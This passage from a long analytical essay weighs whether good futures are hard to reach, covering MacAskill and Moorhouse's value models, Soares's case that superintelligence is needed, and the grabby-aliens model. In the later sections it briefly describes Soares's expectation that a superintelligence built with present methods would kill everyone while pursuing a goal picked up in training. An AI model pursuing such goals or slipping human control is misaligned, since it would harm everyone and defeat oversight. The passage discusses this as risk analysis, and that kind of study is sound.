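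Their forum summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), gives a milder example, with a 10% chance of the best future. They grant that common-sense utopia still seems strongly preferable intuitively, but they think this intuition is mistaken.

Ranking the gamble higher doesn't commit anyone to taking it, though MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that even the ranking seems wrong. Still, they doubt that our intuitions about ideal futures are reliable. People often think one more thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then get it and want something else. Similarly, a society that reached common-sense utopia might come to see how much better it could be. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible, but the later dissatisfaction might be no more reliable than that feeling.

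Even a total utilitarian might find that extra resources add less and less value, because resources could go towards creating infinite value, bargaining with beings who might be simulating our world, or acausal trade, which is cooperation between civilisations that cannot communicate but can predict each other's reasoning. A civilisation would try the most promising options first, so additional galaxies would add less. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that such a future would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual, so the view would remain fussy.

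### A ceiling on value

A more direct way to avoid fanaticism is to suppose that value has a ceiling. Alternatively, value could keep growing without limit but ever more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse set this view aside because small chances of enormous value can still outweigh great certain goods, and each region no longer counts separately. But the view can place small civilisations much closer to the best feasible value. If value grew with the logarithm of one plus the number of flourishing star systems, common-sense utopia would have about 1.4% of the best feasible value and an ideal Milky Way about 53%. Counting people instead of star systems, at a hundred billion per star, would raise these shares to about 33% and 69%.

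If value has a ceiling, it matters whether the ceiling applies to the whole universe or only to the difference humanity makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the first more natural. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and it may contain a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity would then add only a little to an enormous total, and because a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight, the view would again be linear in practice. Suppose the value of the universe is n/(n + k), where n is the number of flourishing star systems anywhere and k is a constant. If aliens already supply far more of these systems than humanity ever could, a second galaxy of human flourishing adds almost exactly as much value as the first.

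This doesn't hold for every curve. Suppose instead that the value of the universe is 1 − e^(−n/k) and that aliens supply U flourishing star systems. If humanity supplies x more, it adds

e^(−U/k) × (1 − e^(−x/k))

The first factor reduces the value of every human future by the same proportion, so it cancels when we compare two human futures. If k is one star system, common-sense utopia has about 63% of all the value humanity could add, however many aliens there are. But everything humanity could add is then almost nothing in absolute terms.

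Alternatively, the ceiling could apply to the difference humanity makes. On these views, only what happens within humanity's domain matters, whatever exists elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare that domain to one of many bubbles rising from the ocean floor. Value is still nearly linear over the range humanity can reach if the ceiling is very high, but further expansion adds little if common-sense utopia would already come close to the ceiling.

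An awkward consequence of such views is that an option can rank higher even though it gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Option A adds 10 either way, for a total of 10 or 110. Option B adds 111 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 89 if it is worth 100, for a total of 111 or 11. B gives the universe better prospects, because 11 or 111 is better than 10 or 110. But if nothing humanity does can count for more than 20, B's gain of 111 counts for at most 20 while its loss of 89 may count in full, so A ranks higher, which violates what decision theorists call stochastic dominance.

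### Goods and bads under a ceiling

Most large futures would contain some suffering or injustice. A view with a low ceiling can count the goods and the bads separately, applying the ceiling to each, or subtract the bads from the goods first and then apply the ceiling once. Take a curve f(x) = x/(x + 1), where x is measured in star systems, so that common-sense utopia gets f(1) = 0.5 and is just mostly great. With g star systems of goods and b of equally weighty bads, the two methods give

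separate: v = f(g) − f(b)

joint: v = f(g − b), when g is at least b

If a civilisation fills all 10²² star systems and uses all but one of them well, the goods score almost exactly 1. The one bad system, or the same amount of badness spread across the universe, subtracts 0.5. Separate addition therefore gives a total just under 0.5, so the future is not mostly great. The bad system is only one part in 10²² of the whole. The same share of the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent.

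Such a view becomes stricter about bads as it becomes more generous about goods. If the curve is steeper, so that common-sense utopia scores 0.8, the single bad system subtracts 0.8 and leaves 0.2. Badness may also have no limit, since it seems one could always make a dystopia twice as bad by making it much bigger. In that case, even smaller amounts of bad would spoil the future.

Joint addition gives very different results. The figures below use the curve f and assume that common-sense utopia uses its star as efficiently as possible.

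| Future | Linear view | Low ceiling, separate | Low ceiling, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ideal Milky Way, nothing beyond | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| All 10²² star systems good except one | almost 1 | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 60% of star systems good, 40% bad | 0.2 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| A million galaxies good, a million bad, plus one common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | almost 0 | 0.5 |

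Under joint addition, almost any large future with more good than bad is near the ceiling, so this is the easygoing view. The last row illustrates the main objection, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call scale-tipping. A million galaxies of flourishing and a million of equally weighty misery cancel out, so that future is exactly as good as extinction. Adding a single happy star system makes the whole future mostly great, and it is hard to believe that so small a change could matter so much.

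In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, forum user OscarD objected instead to adding up goods and bads separately, because it is unclear whether we should count them by moments, lives or galaxies. If we first subtract bad from good within each galaxy, a galaxy with much happiness and a little misery counts as purely good, and the extreme sensitivity to bads largely disappears.

OscarD proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off. One happy star system among two million galaxies would barely change either factor, so it would not tip the scale. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest view of this kind, and agreed that it avoids scale-tipping. But he said the view would still need to apply only to the difference humanity makes, regions would no longer count separately, and near-term extinction would probably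 have positive expected value.

That last problem affects any view with a ceiling but no floor. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, about a one in ten thousand chance of the worst cancels out the value of an otherwise certain best. But if the view also has a floor, further suffering hardly counts in a world already close to it, so a small gain in happiness could outweigh a vast amount of added suffering.

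MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that only a small and implausible share of possible views are easygoing. They make a good case that easygoing views have strange consequences. But linear views do too, and scale-tipping isn't obviously harder to accept than giving up a wonderful world for a 0.001% chance of a better one. In the 2026 thread, Moorhouse was less dismissive of some easygoing positions, such as that of someone who only needs their own part of the universe to go as they wish and nothing morally repugnant to happen elsewhere. He thought such positions might be less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

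### Quality as a product of several factors

A future can also fall short because of flaws unrelated to its size. Since agriculture began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishments or rigid castes, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Common-sense utopia might likewise have flaws that its contented citizens don't notice. They might own digital minds that could have had far better lives, hold a mistaken theory of what makes life go well, or have divided the resources of space badly.

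MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such factors multiply. If six of them score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because of the single bad score. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor has a mean of 0.5, so the product has a mean of 0.5 to the power N. With five factors, the mean is about 0.03, the median is about 0.009, and a quarter of futures score above 0.034.

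The paper gives 0.48 as the best feasible value in this model, but that is the 99.9th percentile. It defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, where the product is about 0.64. A mostly-great future must therefore reach half of that, 0.32. About 0.6% of futures do, which is below the 1% threshold for a fussy view. With only three factors, the proportion would be about 4%.

The result depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If value were the average of the same five factors, about 62% of futures would be mostly great. There are good reasons to multiply some pairs of factors. On total utilitarianism, the value of a population is its size times its average wellbeing, so a vast population whose lives have no value is worth nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that, in individual lives, someone who has severe depression but for whom everything else is going well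 may be closer in wellbeing to an average person than to someone for whom everything is going well.

Multiplication is less convincing for other pairs of factors. A happy, free and just society whose people were all alike would score zero for diversity, so the model would give it no value. Such a society would lack something, but few people would call it worthless. The model also has no natural way to represent futures worse than extinction. If factors could be negative, two terrible features would multiply to give a positive value.

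The assumption that the five factors are independent is just as doubtful, because a society that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably also reason carefully about population and justice. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same value, the mean product rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and about 13% of futures are mostly great. Moorhouse accepted this point in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*. He quoted the argument in a later essay in the series that correlation can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any factor on average.

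Carl Shulman, who has written widely on the long-term future, raised a different problem there. If value is extremely fragile, he argued, any improvement we make will leave many other factors wrong, so the future will still be a failure. Moving from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible value is a tenfold gain but adds almost no value. He concluded that most of what we can achieve lies in worlds where value is robust, for instance because better reasoning and bargaining reliably correct mistakes. MacAskill agreed that this would follow if value depended on a hundred factors, but perhaps not if it depended on five. He also objected that if value is robust because some moral view puts a low ceiling on it, we cannot assume that reaching 100% on that view matters as much as reaching 100% on a linear one.

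### Uncertainty between moral views

That objection matters to anyone who is unsure which view is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who divides their confidence equally among three utilitarian views. On one, value has no limits; on another, it has an upper limit but no lower limit; and on the third, it has both.

| Outcome | No limits | Ceiling only | Ceiling and floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
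| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −10,000 | −1 |

The 0.0001 stands in for any very small number. The obvious method is to average each row. Common-sense utopia then gets (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, so it counts as mostly great.

But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, and our only basis for that is that we chose to write 0 and 1 in every column. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest comparing the views in pairs instead. The view without limits and the view with only a ceiling treat suffering the same way, so the worst feasible future should have the same number on both. Making those numbers match multiplies the "no limits" column by 10,000. The two views with a ceiling agree about good outcomes, so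 their columns stay as they are. Common-sense utopia now averages about 0.87 and the best feasible future about 3,334, so common-sense utopia has fallen from 53% of the value of the best feasible future to less than 0.03%.

Changing from simple averaging to pairwise comparison can reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious option offers a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction, while a bold option offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Assume that eutopia is as good as the best feasible future and dystopia as bad as the worst. Under simple averaging, the cautious option is better, because it is worth 0.53 and the bold one is worth about −333, which is far worse than extinction. Under pairwise comparison, the bold option is better, because it is worth about 1,667 and the cautious one about 167.

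A third method rescales the views so that the value of possible outcomes varies by the same typical amount on each, which prevents any view from having higher stakes in general. When MacAskill and Moorhouse tried this with their figures, the cautious option scored only slightly higher than the other.

They have a good argument against simple averaging. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On the view without limits, this would have made the best feasible future over a billion times more valuable. Simple averaging still gives that future a score of 1, so every choice of familiar size would have shrunk to less than a billionth of its former importance on that view. It would be strange if discovering a bigger universe made a view that cares about size almost irrelevant to our decisions.

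Pairwise comparison has the opposite fault, since a view with enormous stakes can dominate even if we think it is probably false. Suppose someone is only 1% confident in the view without limits and divides the rest equally between the other two. With the same rescaled figures, common-sense utopia still has less than 1% of the value of the best feasible future. So anyone who adopted a ceiling to escape fanaticism would still face it if they had a small doubt about the ceiling. One reply is that people who hold the view without limits should care most about having influence in worlds where even more value is possible, and so should give up influence in ours. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this reply but draw no strong conclusions about how to compare views.

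All these methods assume, as the scale does, that any two futures can be compared, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "a very substantive assumption". Someone might think that common-sense utopia and a universe full of unfamiliar minds are good in such different ways that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good either. If the two futures were equally good, a slight improvement to common-sense utopia would make it the better one, and this person denies that it would. They can still rank both futures above extinction and prefer a common-sense utopia without hidden flaws to one with them. But they cannot say what fraction of the larger future's value the smaller one has, so they have no basis for claiming that a civilisation loses most of the achievable value by staying small.

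## The argument that superintelligence is needed

On a linear view, a mostly-great future has to use most of the resources within reach and use them nearly as well as anyone could. In his 2022 essay, Nate Soares argued that people who never build superintelligence would probably fail at both. His colleague Rob Bensinger expanded the essay from a shorter draft and devised many of its categories. Their case comes down to this:

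1. Civilisations with superintelligence will probably reach our part of the universe, and humans without it could not stop them from taking over.
2. Even if nobody else came, unaided humans would turn matter and energy into worthwhile lives far less efficiently than a superintelligence could.
3. Much of the value a future could have lies in minds very unlike ours, which unaided humans could neither build nor become.
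4. What the future should look like is a subtle question, and humans would answer it less well without superintelligent help.
5. A superintelligence that aimed at what people would ideally want could overcome all these limits.
6. So a civilisation that gives up superintelligence for good will probably lose most of the value it could have had.

The first premise should worry even someone with an easygoing view, because a common-sense utopia would end if aliens killed the people in it. The second and third matter mainly to people who think human lives on a human scale fall far short of the best possible.

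Soares saw no plausible way for humanity to renounce superintelligence forever, so he used an artificial scenario. In it, we live in a simulation, and whoever runs it keeps stopping us from developing advanced AI or radically increasing human intelligence. This is stricter than permanently renouncing superintelligence, which would still allow enhanced humans and emulated brains. Soares says the outcome depends a lot on how much enhancement or AI assistance is allowed, so his figures for unaided humans are probably too pessimistic for a society that only refuses to build superintelligent machines.

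### Seven kinds of outcome

Bensinger asked Soares how likely each of seven outcomes was in different scenarios. Two of the scenarios concern humans who never build superintelligence.

| Outcome | Standard | Humans left alone | Allowing for aliens | Aliens or their AI in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | 3% | under 1% |
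| Weak utopia | Below 95%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans | 68% | 15% | 2% |
| Pretty good | Below that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% | 21% | 26% |
| Conscious meh | Below that, but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 7% | 15% | 17% |
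| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% | 51% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

For humans left alone, Soares gave odds of 10:50:2:5:5:1. These add up to 73, so the probability of a strong utopia is 10/73, or about 14%. To allow for aliens, he gave a 20% chance that humans keep control, 50% that evolved aliens take over and 30% that a misaligned AI built by aliens does. Bensinger rounded the resulting odds to 1:5:7:5:14:1. The last column is the one before it minus the human share. It is not in the essay, and it is approximate because the odds are rounded.

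Soares calls his probabilities "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff". They don't come from a model, and he expected to find some inconsistent if he thought about them longer. The broad pattern is more informative than any single number. Utopia becomes much less likely once aliens are involved, with the combined probability of the two utopias falling from 82% to 18%.

Soares treats utopia as practically certain if humans have a superintelligence that does what they would ideally want. One reader objected that this is nearly true by definition, since the scenario assumes that people have solved every problem of getting the superintelligence to do what they want. The objection is fair, and the assumption covers far more than alignment in the usual sense.

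The classes come without a theory of value, and readers who asked for one were told to use their own idea of what is good. But most of the standards assume a civilisation that fills the reachable universe. Common-sense utopia therefore counts as "conscious meh" if value grows in proportion to the resources used, though it might count as a "strong utopia" if value has a low upper limit.

### What "necessary" means on these numbers

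Soares guesses that giving up superintelligence would make the future "orders of magnitude worse". This is hard to reconcile with an 82% chance of utopia for humans left alone. Part of the explanation is that a future can count as a weak utopia without achieving any minimum share of the potential value. It only has to be as good as a universe full of flourishing human civilisations. If the best use of the same resources is a thousand times better than that, a weak utopia could achieve as little as 0.001 of the potential value.

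Let *w* be the average value of a weak utopia. If we ignore the less likely classes, the expected value of the future for humans left alone is at least

0.14 × 0.95 + 0.68*w*, or about 0.13 + 0.68*w*

The expected value is 0.14 if *w* is 0.01 and 0.47 if *w* is 0.5. It passes 0.5, the bar for a mostly-great future, when *w* is about 0.54. Even if weak utopias were worth nothing, the strong ones would keep the expected value at 0.13, more than an eighth of the value of the best feasible future.

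Soares's "orders of magnitude" guess was about renunciation in general, where aliens are a threat. In that case, the 3% chance of a strong utopia makes the expected value at least about 0.03, or at most about 35 times worse than the best, unless the weak dystopias are very bad. "Orders of magnitude" is therefore still too strong for the average. It fits the typical outcome better, because 60% of the probability now falls in the bottom classes, where a future may be worth almost nothing.

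Soares gives unaided humans a one in seven chance of a future worth at least 95% of what was possible, provided nobody interferes, so by "necessary" he must mean that a near-best future is improbable without superintelligence, not impossible. How improbable depends mostly on the premise about aliens.

### The argument from early arrival

Soares puts the odds at 4:1 that aliens, or an AI they built, would eventually overpower a humanity without superintelligence. He starts from how early humans seem to have appeared, within roughly a billion years of the first opportunity. If intelligent life is very rare, a species could arise at any point in the long period when the chemistry allows it. If it is common, some species will spread at a large fraction of the speed of light and take the resources they find, so new species can only arise early, before space fills up. Our early arrival therefore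 favours the view that intelligent life is common, though Soares calls this weak-to-moderate evidence.

He also infers from when humans appeared that the nearest expanding aliens are more than 100 million light years away. Intelligent life might have evolved on Earth about 100 million years sooner if dinosaurs hadn't delayed it, and no aliens took the planet in the meantime.

Many of these ideas come from Robin Hanson, though Soares had not read the paper that develops them. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, and prevent any species like ours from arising there and seeing an empty sky. The model has only three parameters: how steeply the chance of such a civilisation appearing rises with time, how often they appear, and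 how fast they spread.

The first number comes from a theory the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Getting from dead matter to people takes many steps, and Carter thought some are hard, meaning each would take much longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *T* is then proportional to *T* to the power *n*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance of completing them all.

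On the rare planets where all the hard steps happen, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, and the time left after the last one is about as long as the gap between steps. If Earth is habitable for 5.4 billion years in total and has passed *e* hard steps, each gap should last about 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives *e* = 12.5. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which gives *e* = 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use six for most of their estimates and consider three to twelve plausible.

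This power law makes humans look very early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times longer, so nearly all civilisations should arise on long-lived planets, and most should arise far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years. Our early arrival would make sense if grabby civilisations will soon occupy everything, because species like ours could then appear only before that happens.

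To estimate how often grabby civilisations appear, Hanson and colleagues treat today as a typical starting date for one, whether or not humans ever become grabby. They infer how fast these civilisations expand from our not seeing any. Suppose aliens a billion light years away started expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, their light would reach us after one billion years and the aliens themselves after ten, so they would be a huge, obvious patch in our sky for nine billion years. At 90% of the speed of light, that interval shrinks to about 110 million years. Since we see no such patch, grabby civilisations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

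The model implies that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

If this is right, the best feasible future would include far fewer than the 20 billion galaxies within reach, because other civilisations will take nearly all of them. A civilisation that stayed small would then give up a smaller share of what it could have held. Hanson and colleagues count the Milky Way as about a thousand average galaxies because it has so many stars. On that count, a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would have between 0.003% and 1% of the territory it could have held, compared with about one 20-millionth if the universe were otherwise empty. On a linear view, even 1% of the territory would give only a small fraction of the achievable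 value.

### Doubts about the aliens

The power law is the most disputed part of the model. Carter defended hard steps by noting that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If evolution normally produced intelligence much faster, he argued, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth, and he could think of no reason for the delay. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests a reason. Earth's surface was at first unfit for animals and even for complex cells, and the right conditions arose one after another on geological timescales. Humans would then have appeared roughly when Earth became habitable for them, without any improbable steps.

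Supporters of hard steps also point out that some crucial events, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that something can happen only once without being improbable. They claim to have a testable alternative to Carter's argument, not a refutation of it.

If they are right, the case that humans are surprisingly early becomes much weaker. Their objection damages Hanson's estimates more than Soares's premise, because it doesn't make aliens less likely. If planets reliably produce something like us once conditions are right, that suggests intelligent life is fairly common, which makes it harder to explain why nobody has taken Earth already.

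Humans might also look early only because planets around small, long-lived stars are bad places for life. These planets often keep one side permanently facing their star and suffer from flares, and they may lose their atmospheres early. Hanson and colleagues answer that these problems matter less on ocean-covered worlds, which seem to be common. But nobody knows whether such worlds produce technological species. There is also a more basic doubt about reasoning from our date. According to *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, Ćirković and Balbi have argued that being typical in time is not a well-defined idea.

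The conclusion also depends on how we should reason from our own existence. On the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. On the self-indication assumption, a theory also gains credibility in proportion to how many observers like us it predicts. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption. Olson (2020) found that the self-indication assumption favours a higher rate of expansionist life, though not so high that aliens would have occupied our region before we existed.

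Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, shows how much this choice matters, using a simpler model without hard steps. Each galaxy has a constant chance λ per unit of time of launching something that spreads and prevents new observers from arising, such as self-copying probes. Very few launches are enough to fill the universe. If they began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now with one launch per million galaxies at a tenth of light speed, or one per billion galaxies at close to light speed. The full share is

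f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where k depends on the speed and the starting date. If observers like us arise in proportion to λ, and only in the part that is still empty, their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This is greatest when kλ = 1, which makes f about 0.63. So the self-indication assumption favours a universe that is already more than half taken. But on the self-sampling assumption, our existence in an empty region tells us almost nothing, because even a nearly full universe has some empty regions and any observers like us must live in them. Kipping notes that there is no settled theory of which assumption to use.

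An empty-looking sky may also be weak evidence of how fast alien civilisations expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expanding civilisations would be visible. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes aliens make might be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case the aliens could be spreading more slowly, and we would have no direct evidence of how fast they will arrive.

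### Whether humans would lose

Even if aliens are on their way, the grabby aliens model doesn't imply that they would overpower us. Hanson and colleagues deliberately leave open whether civilisations that meet would fight or settle on a peaceful border. Soares himself adds the claim that they would overpower us, because he thinks human minds, which can hold fewer than ten things in working memory, could not compete with minds that can attend to millions of complex thoughts at once. He expects many aliens to be grudging trading partners who would kill us if we were weak, and a smaller number to be friendly. Between civilisations with equally advanced technology, he expects trade rather than war, because neither could easily destroy the other.

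So the premise depends on humans still being technologically behind when the aliens arrive. That is uncertain, since even the earliest date in Hanson's range gives us 200 million years to prepare. If technology has a limit that human researchers could reach in that time, superintelligent aliens might be quicker and cleverer but have no better weapons. They might still win through better strategy or by manipulating people. But if defending a galaxy is much easier than conquering one, a less intelligent civilisation might keep what it has.

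Odds of 4:1 require quite high confidence that aliens exist within reach, that they are willing to take our territory, and that humans would be unable to stop them. If each of these is equally likely given the ones before it, each needs a probability of about 93% for the total to reach 80%. At 70% each, the total is about 34%. Reasonable people could hold either set of numbers. With the second, Soares's own odds for a civilisation that is left alone would imply a better than even chance of utopia without superintelligence.

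The size of the loss depends on what the aliens would do with the space. Soares thinks it likely, at odds of two or three to one, that few advanced alien species are conscious, though he gives a one in four chance that his whole picture is badly wrong. This partly explains why he puts so much of the probability in his table on "unconscious meh". He regards consciousness as an accident of our evolutionary history that other intelligent species might lack. Anyone who thinks evolved intelligence usually comes with experience should expect a better outcome from an alien universe and worry less about this premise. Soares also thinks that meeting aliens would probably enrich the future, even though humans would control less of it.

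Timing also matters more on some moral views than on others. Complex life on Earth has only about a billion years left anyway, so most of a peaceful civilisation's history there might be over when the aliens come. On an easygoing view, the invasion might then destroy little value, but on a linear view it could destroy almost all of it, because most of the stars' energy would still be unspent.

### Using the resources without help

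If no aliens come, the case depends on whether humans would use the universe's resources badly. Soares offers little direct argument that they would, beyond the general point that more intelligence solves more problems. Humans could fall far short of the best use, since a civilisation that lived on starlight would get less than a fiftieth of the energy it could extract from the same matter with black holes.

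But humans can work on engineering problems for a very long time, and the most detailed design for settling other galaxies doesn't assume superintelligence. Soares concedes that people with today's intelligence would eventually capture a great many stars, as long as dissatisfied groups were always free to leave and try something new. Without that freedom, he sees a big risk that a bad society becomes permanent and never makes much use of the stars. The remaining part of the premise is about how people would use the energy, and much of that depends on which minds they could create.

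### New kinds of mind

Soares expects the best possible future to look "unrecognizably alien". He wants people to build, become and befriend minds that fulfil human ideals better than our present brains do, and he believes that machines can be people who deserve the same respect as anyone else. He thinks that keeping human intelligence at its present level would prevent us from exploring most of what there is to explore and lose a huge part of the potential value.

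Comparing humans with other animals gives this argument some support. A dog can enjoy affection, play and food, but it can't read a novel, follow a proof or keep a promise, and it has no idea what it is missing. There may be goods as far beyond us as novels are beyond dogs. We can't infer from our inability to imagine such goods whether they exist or how good they would be. But the comparison gives no reason to think that the step from humans to superintelligence would be as large as the step from dogs to humans.

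One reply is that many of the greatest goods are already available to us. People can love, understand, make beautiful things and live as they choose, and a civilisation of ordinary humans spread across many galaxies would have these goods in enormous quantities. Someone who thinks they are most of what matters will doubt that stranger minds could double the value of such a future, let alone multiply it by a thousand. Soares accepts part of this reply. His weak utopias can consist entirely of human lives, and he says there is still a lot to explore among minds not much more intelligent than ours.

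The disagreement is about the ratio *h*, the value of a universe full of flourishing humans divided by the value of the same universe full of the best feasible minds. If *h* is below 0.5, humans who fill the universe with people like themselves cannot have a mostly-great future. The goods already available to us show that *h* is above zero, and the comparison with dogs shows that it might be small, but neither comes close to measuring it. The best evidence would be about how widely value-efficiency varies, and there is little of it.

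Greater minds may also need more resources. A mind that uses as much energy as a million human brains is the better use of that energy only if it is worth more than a million human lives. Soares is unsure whether the largest minds anyone has proposed, which would use the whole output of a star, would be worth the energy. Perhaps the extra matter would only help them prove a few more theorems, and the same energy would do more good supporting whole civilisations of smaller minds. If his doubt is justified, the best minds might differ from ours in what they can feel and care about without being vastly more intelligent.

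That would weaken the link between new minds and superintelligence. Enhanced humans and emulated brains would themselves be new kinds of mind, and either could design others. The link holds if only a superintelligence could work out which minds to create, or if superintelligences would themselves have the most valuable lives. Soares can't easily rely on the second possibility, because he is about 90% confident that, among hundreds of superintelligent AIs built more or less at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. People who set out to build a conscious superintelligence might well succeed, but they would first have to understand consciousness. For Soares, then, superintelligence matters mainly as the designer of other minds, and the third premise becomes a claim about how much humans could discover by themselves.

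### Why superintelligence is far from sufficient

Much of the essay is about how superintelligence could go wrong. Soares ranks four possible futures and guesses that each is much less valuable than the one before. In the best, a superintelligence serves what people would ideally want. The second is run by unaided humans, the third by a random alien species, and the last by the kind of superintelligence he expects present methods to produce. That superintelligence would kill everyone and fill the universe with something worthless, such as tiny molecular shapes that happen to satisfy a goal it picked up in training.

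Soares trusts unknown aliens more than machines that people built because natural selection shaped the aliens too. Creatures that evolved in groups and raised young might end up with some concern for others, as humans did. Developers train AI systems to perform well at chosen tasks, which gives much less reason to expect such concern. Soares adds that letting AIs compete to reproduce wouldn't fix this, because it would copy only a few of the conditions that made people kind.

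He ranked never building superintelligence above building it badly, so he wanted people to delay it until they knew how to control it. He thought the most promising way to gain that time was to use an early, limited AI only to stop others from building dangerous systems. People could then take as long as they needed to solve the harder problem of building an AI that can safely pursue open-ended goals. Even that AI might only set some guardrails and leave most choices about the future to people.

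Soares's later warnings are about superintelligence built soon. In *The Problem* (2025), research scientists at his institute, MIRI, predict "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. In the same year, Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another founder of the field. Adler's review, which has the same title, explains why they think the first attempt is so dangerous. People can replace a lost spacecraft, but they may all die if they lose control of a superintelligence. Someone who believes all of this might never want superintelligence, or might still want it in a later century, as Soares did in 2022, when he called himself "pro-singularity" in the same essay that predicted disaster. These warnings therefore don't show whether he or Yudkowsky still hopes that people will build it one day.

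## Good futures without superintelligent machines

Soares estimated that humans who never build superintelligence and never meet hostile aliens have an 82% chance of reaching some kind of utopia. They might get there through ordinary people and a lot of time, AI that stays a tool, or people with enhanced or emulated brains. They would also have to keep anyone from building superintelligence for as long as their future lasts.

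### Ordinary people and plenty of time

In the good versions of Soares's scenario, people do "the same things the superintelligence would have done, but the long way". He thinks minds like ours could probably do a decent amount of that work if vast numbers of people collaborated in just the right way and were willing to go very slowly.

A peaceful civilisation near the Sun would have enough people to do its research without superintelligent machines. If one in a thousand of its hundred billion citizens did research for a billion years, they would put in 10¹⁷ years of work. The world's current researchers, who number roughly ten million, would put in 10⁹ years of work in a century, one hundred-millionth as much.

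Extra labour helps only with problems that people can divide among themselves. No engineer understands every part of an airliner, but each team can design its part while knowing little about the rest. An idea that makes sense only to someone who can hold a thousand things in mind at once might stay undiscovered however many people looked for it. Nobody knows how common such ideas are. Better notation sometimes makes a hard idea manageable, as algebraic notation did for problems that earlier mathematicians worked through in words.

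A long search may also turn up discoveries that people can't survive. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) discusses "recipes for ruin", instructions so simple and cheap to follow that one person or a small group could use them to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks people will probably find some eventually under our present institutions, and that superintelligence would greatly speed this up. Researchers have already accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, far deadlier.

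The danger of a discovery depends partly on what people have built before it. A new virus does little harm to an immune population, and long-range missiles threaten a country less if it already has a working shield. A slow civilisation has more time to build such defences first. But Nielsen thinks some discoveries may be extremely hard to defend against, perhaps including a recipe for tiny machines that copy themselves without limit. The only protection would then be to avoid the research that leads to them. Still, if superintelligence weren't coming soon, he would probably leave this worry to future generations, because people have coped surprisingly well with the problems that science creates.

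Soares is similarly optimistic. He thinks hardly anything in nature could kill everyone once people have spread a little way into space. He also wants dissatisfied groups to always be free to leave, which would let a civilisation survive the failure of any one society.

### AI that stays a tool

Most people who oppose superintelligence still want a lot of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes banning artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as superintelligence. He defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing cognitive tasks well) at or above the level of top human experts. He wants governments to prevent it by limiting the computing power anyone may use to train or run AI, and by making developers liable for the harm their most dangerous systems do.

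He calls everything short of that combination Tool AI. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is extremely capable but narrow. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. Systems with two of the three properties are more useful but also riskier.

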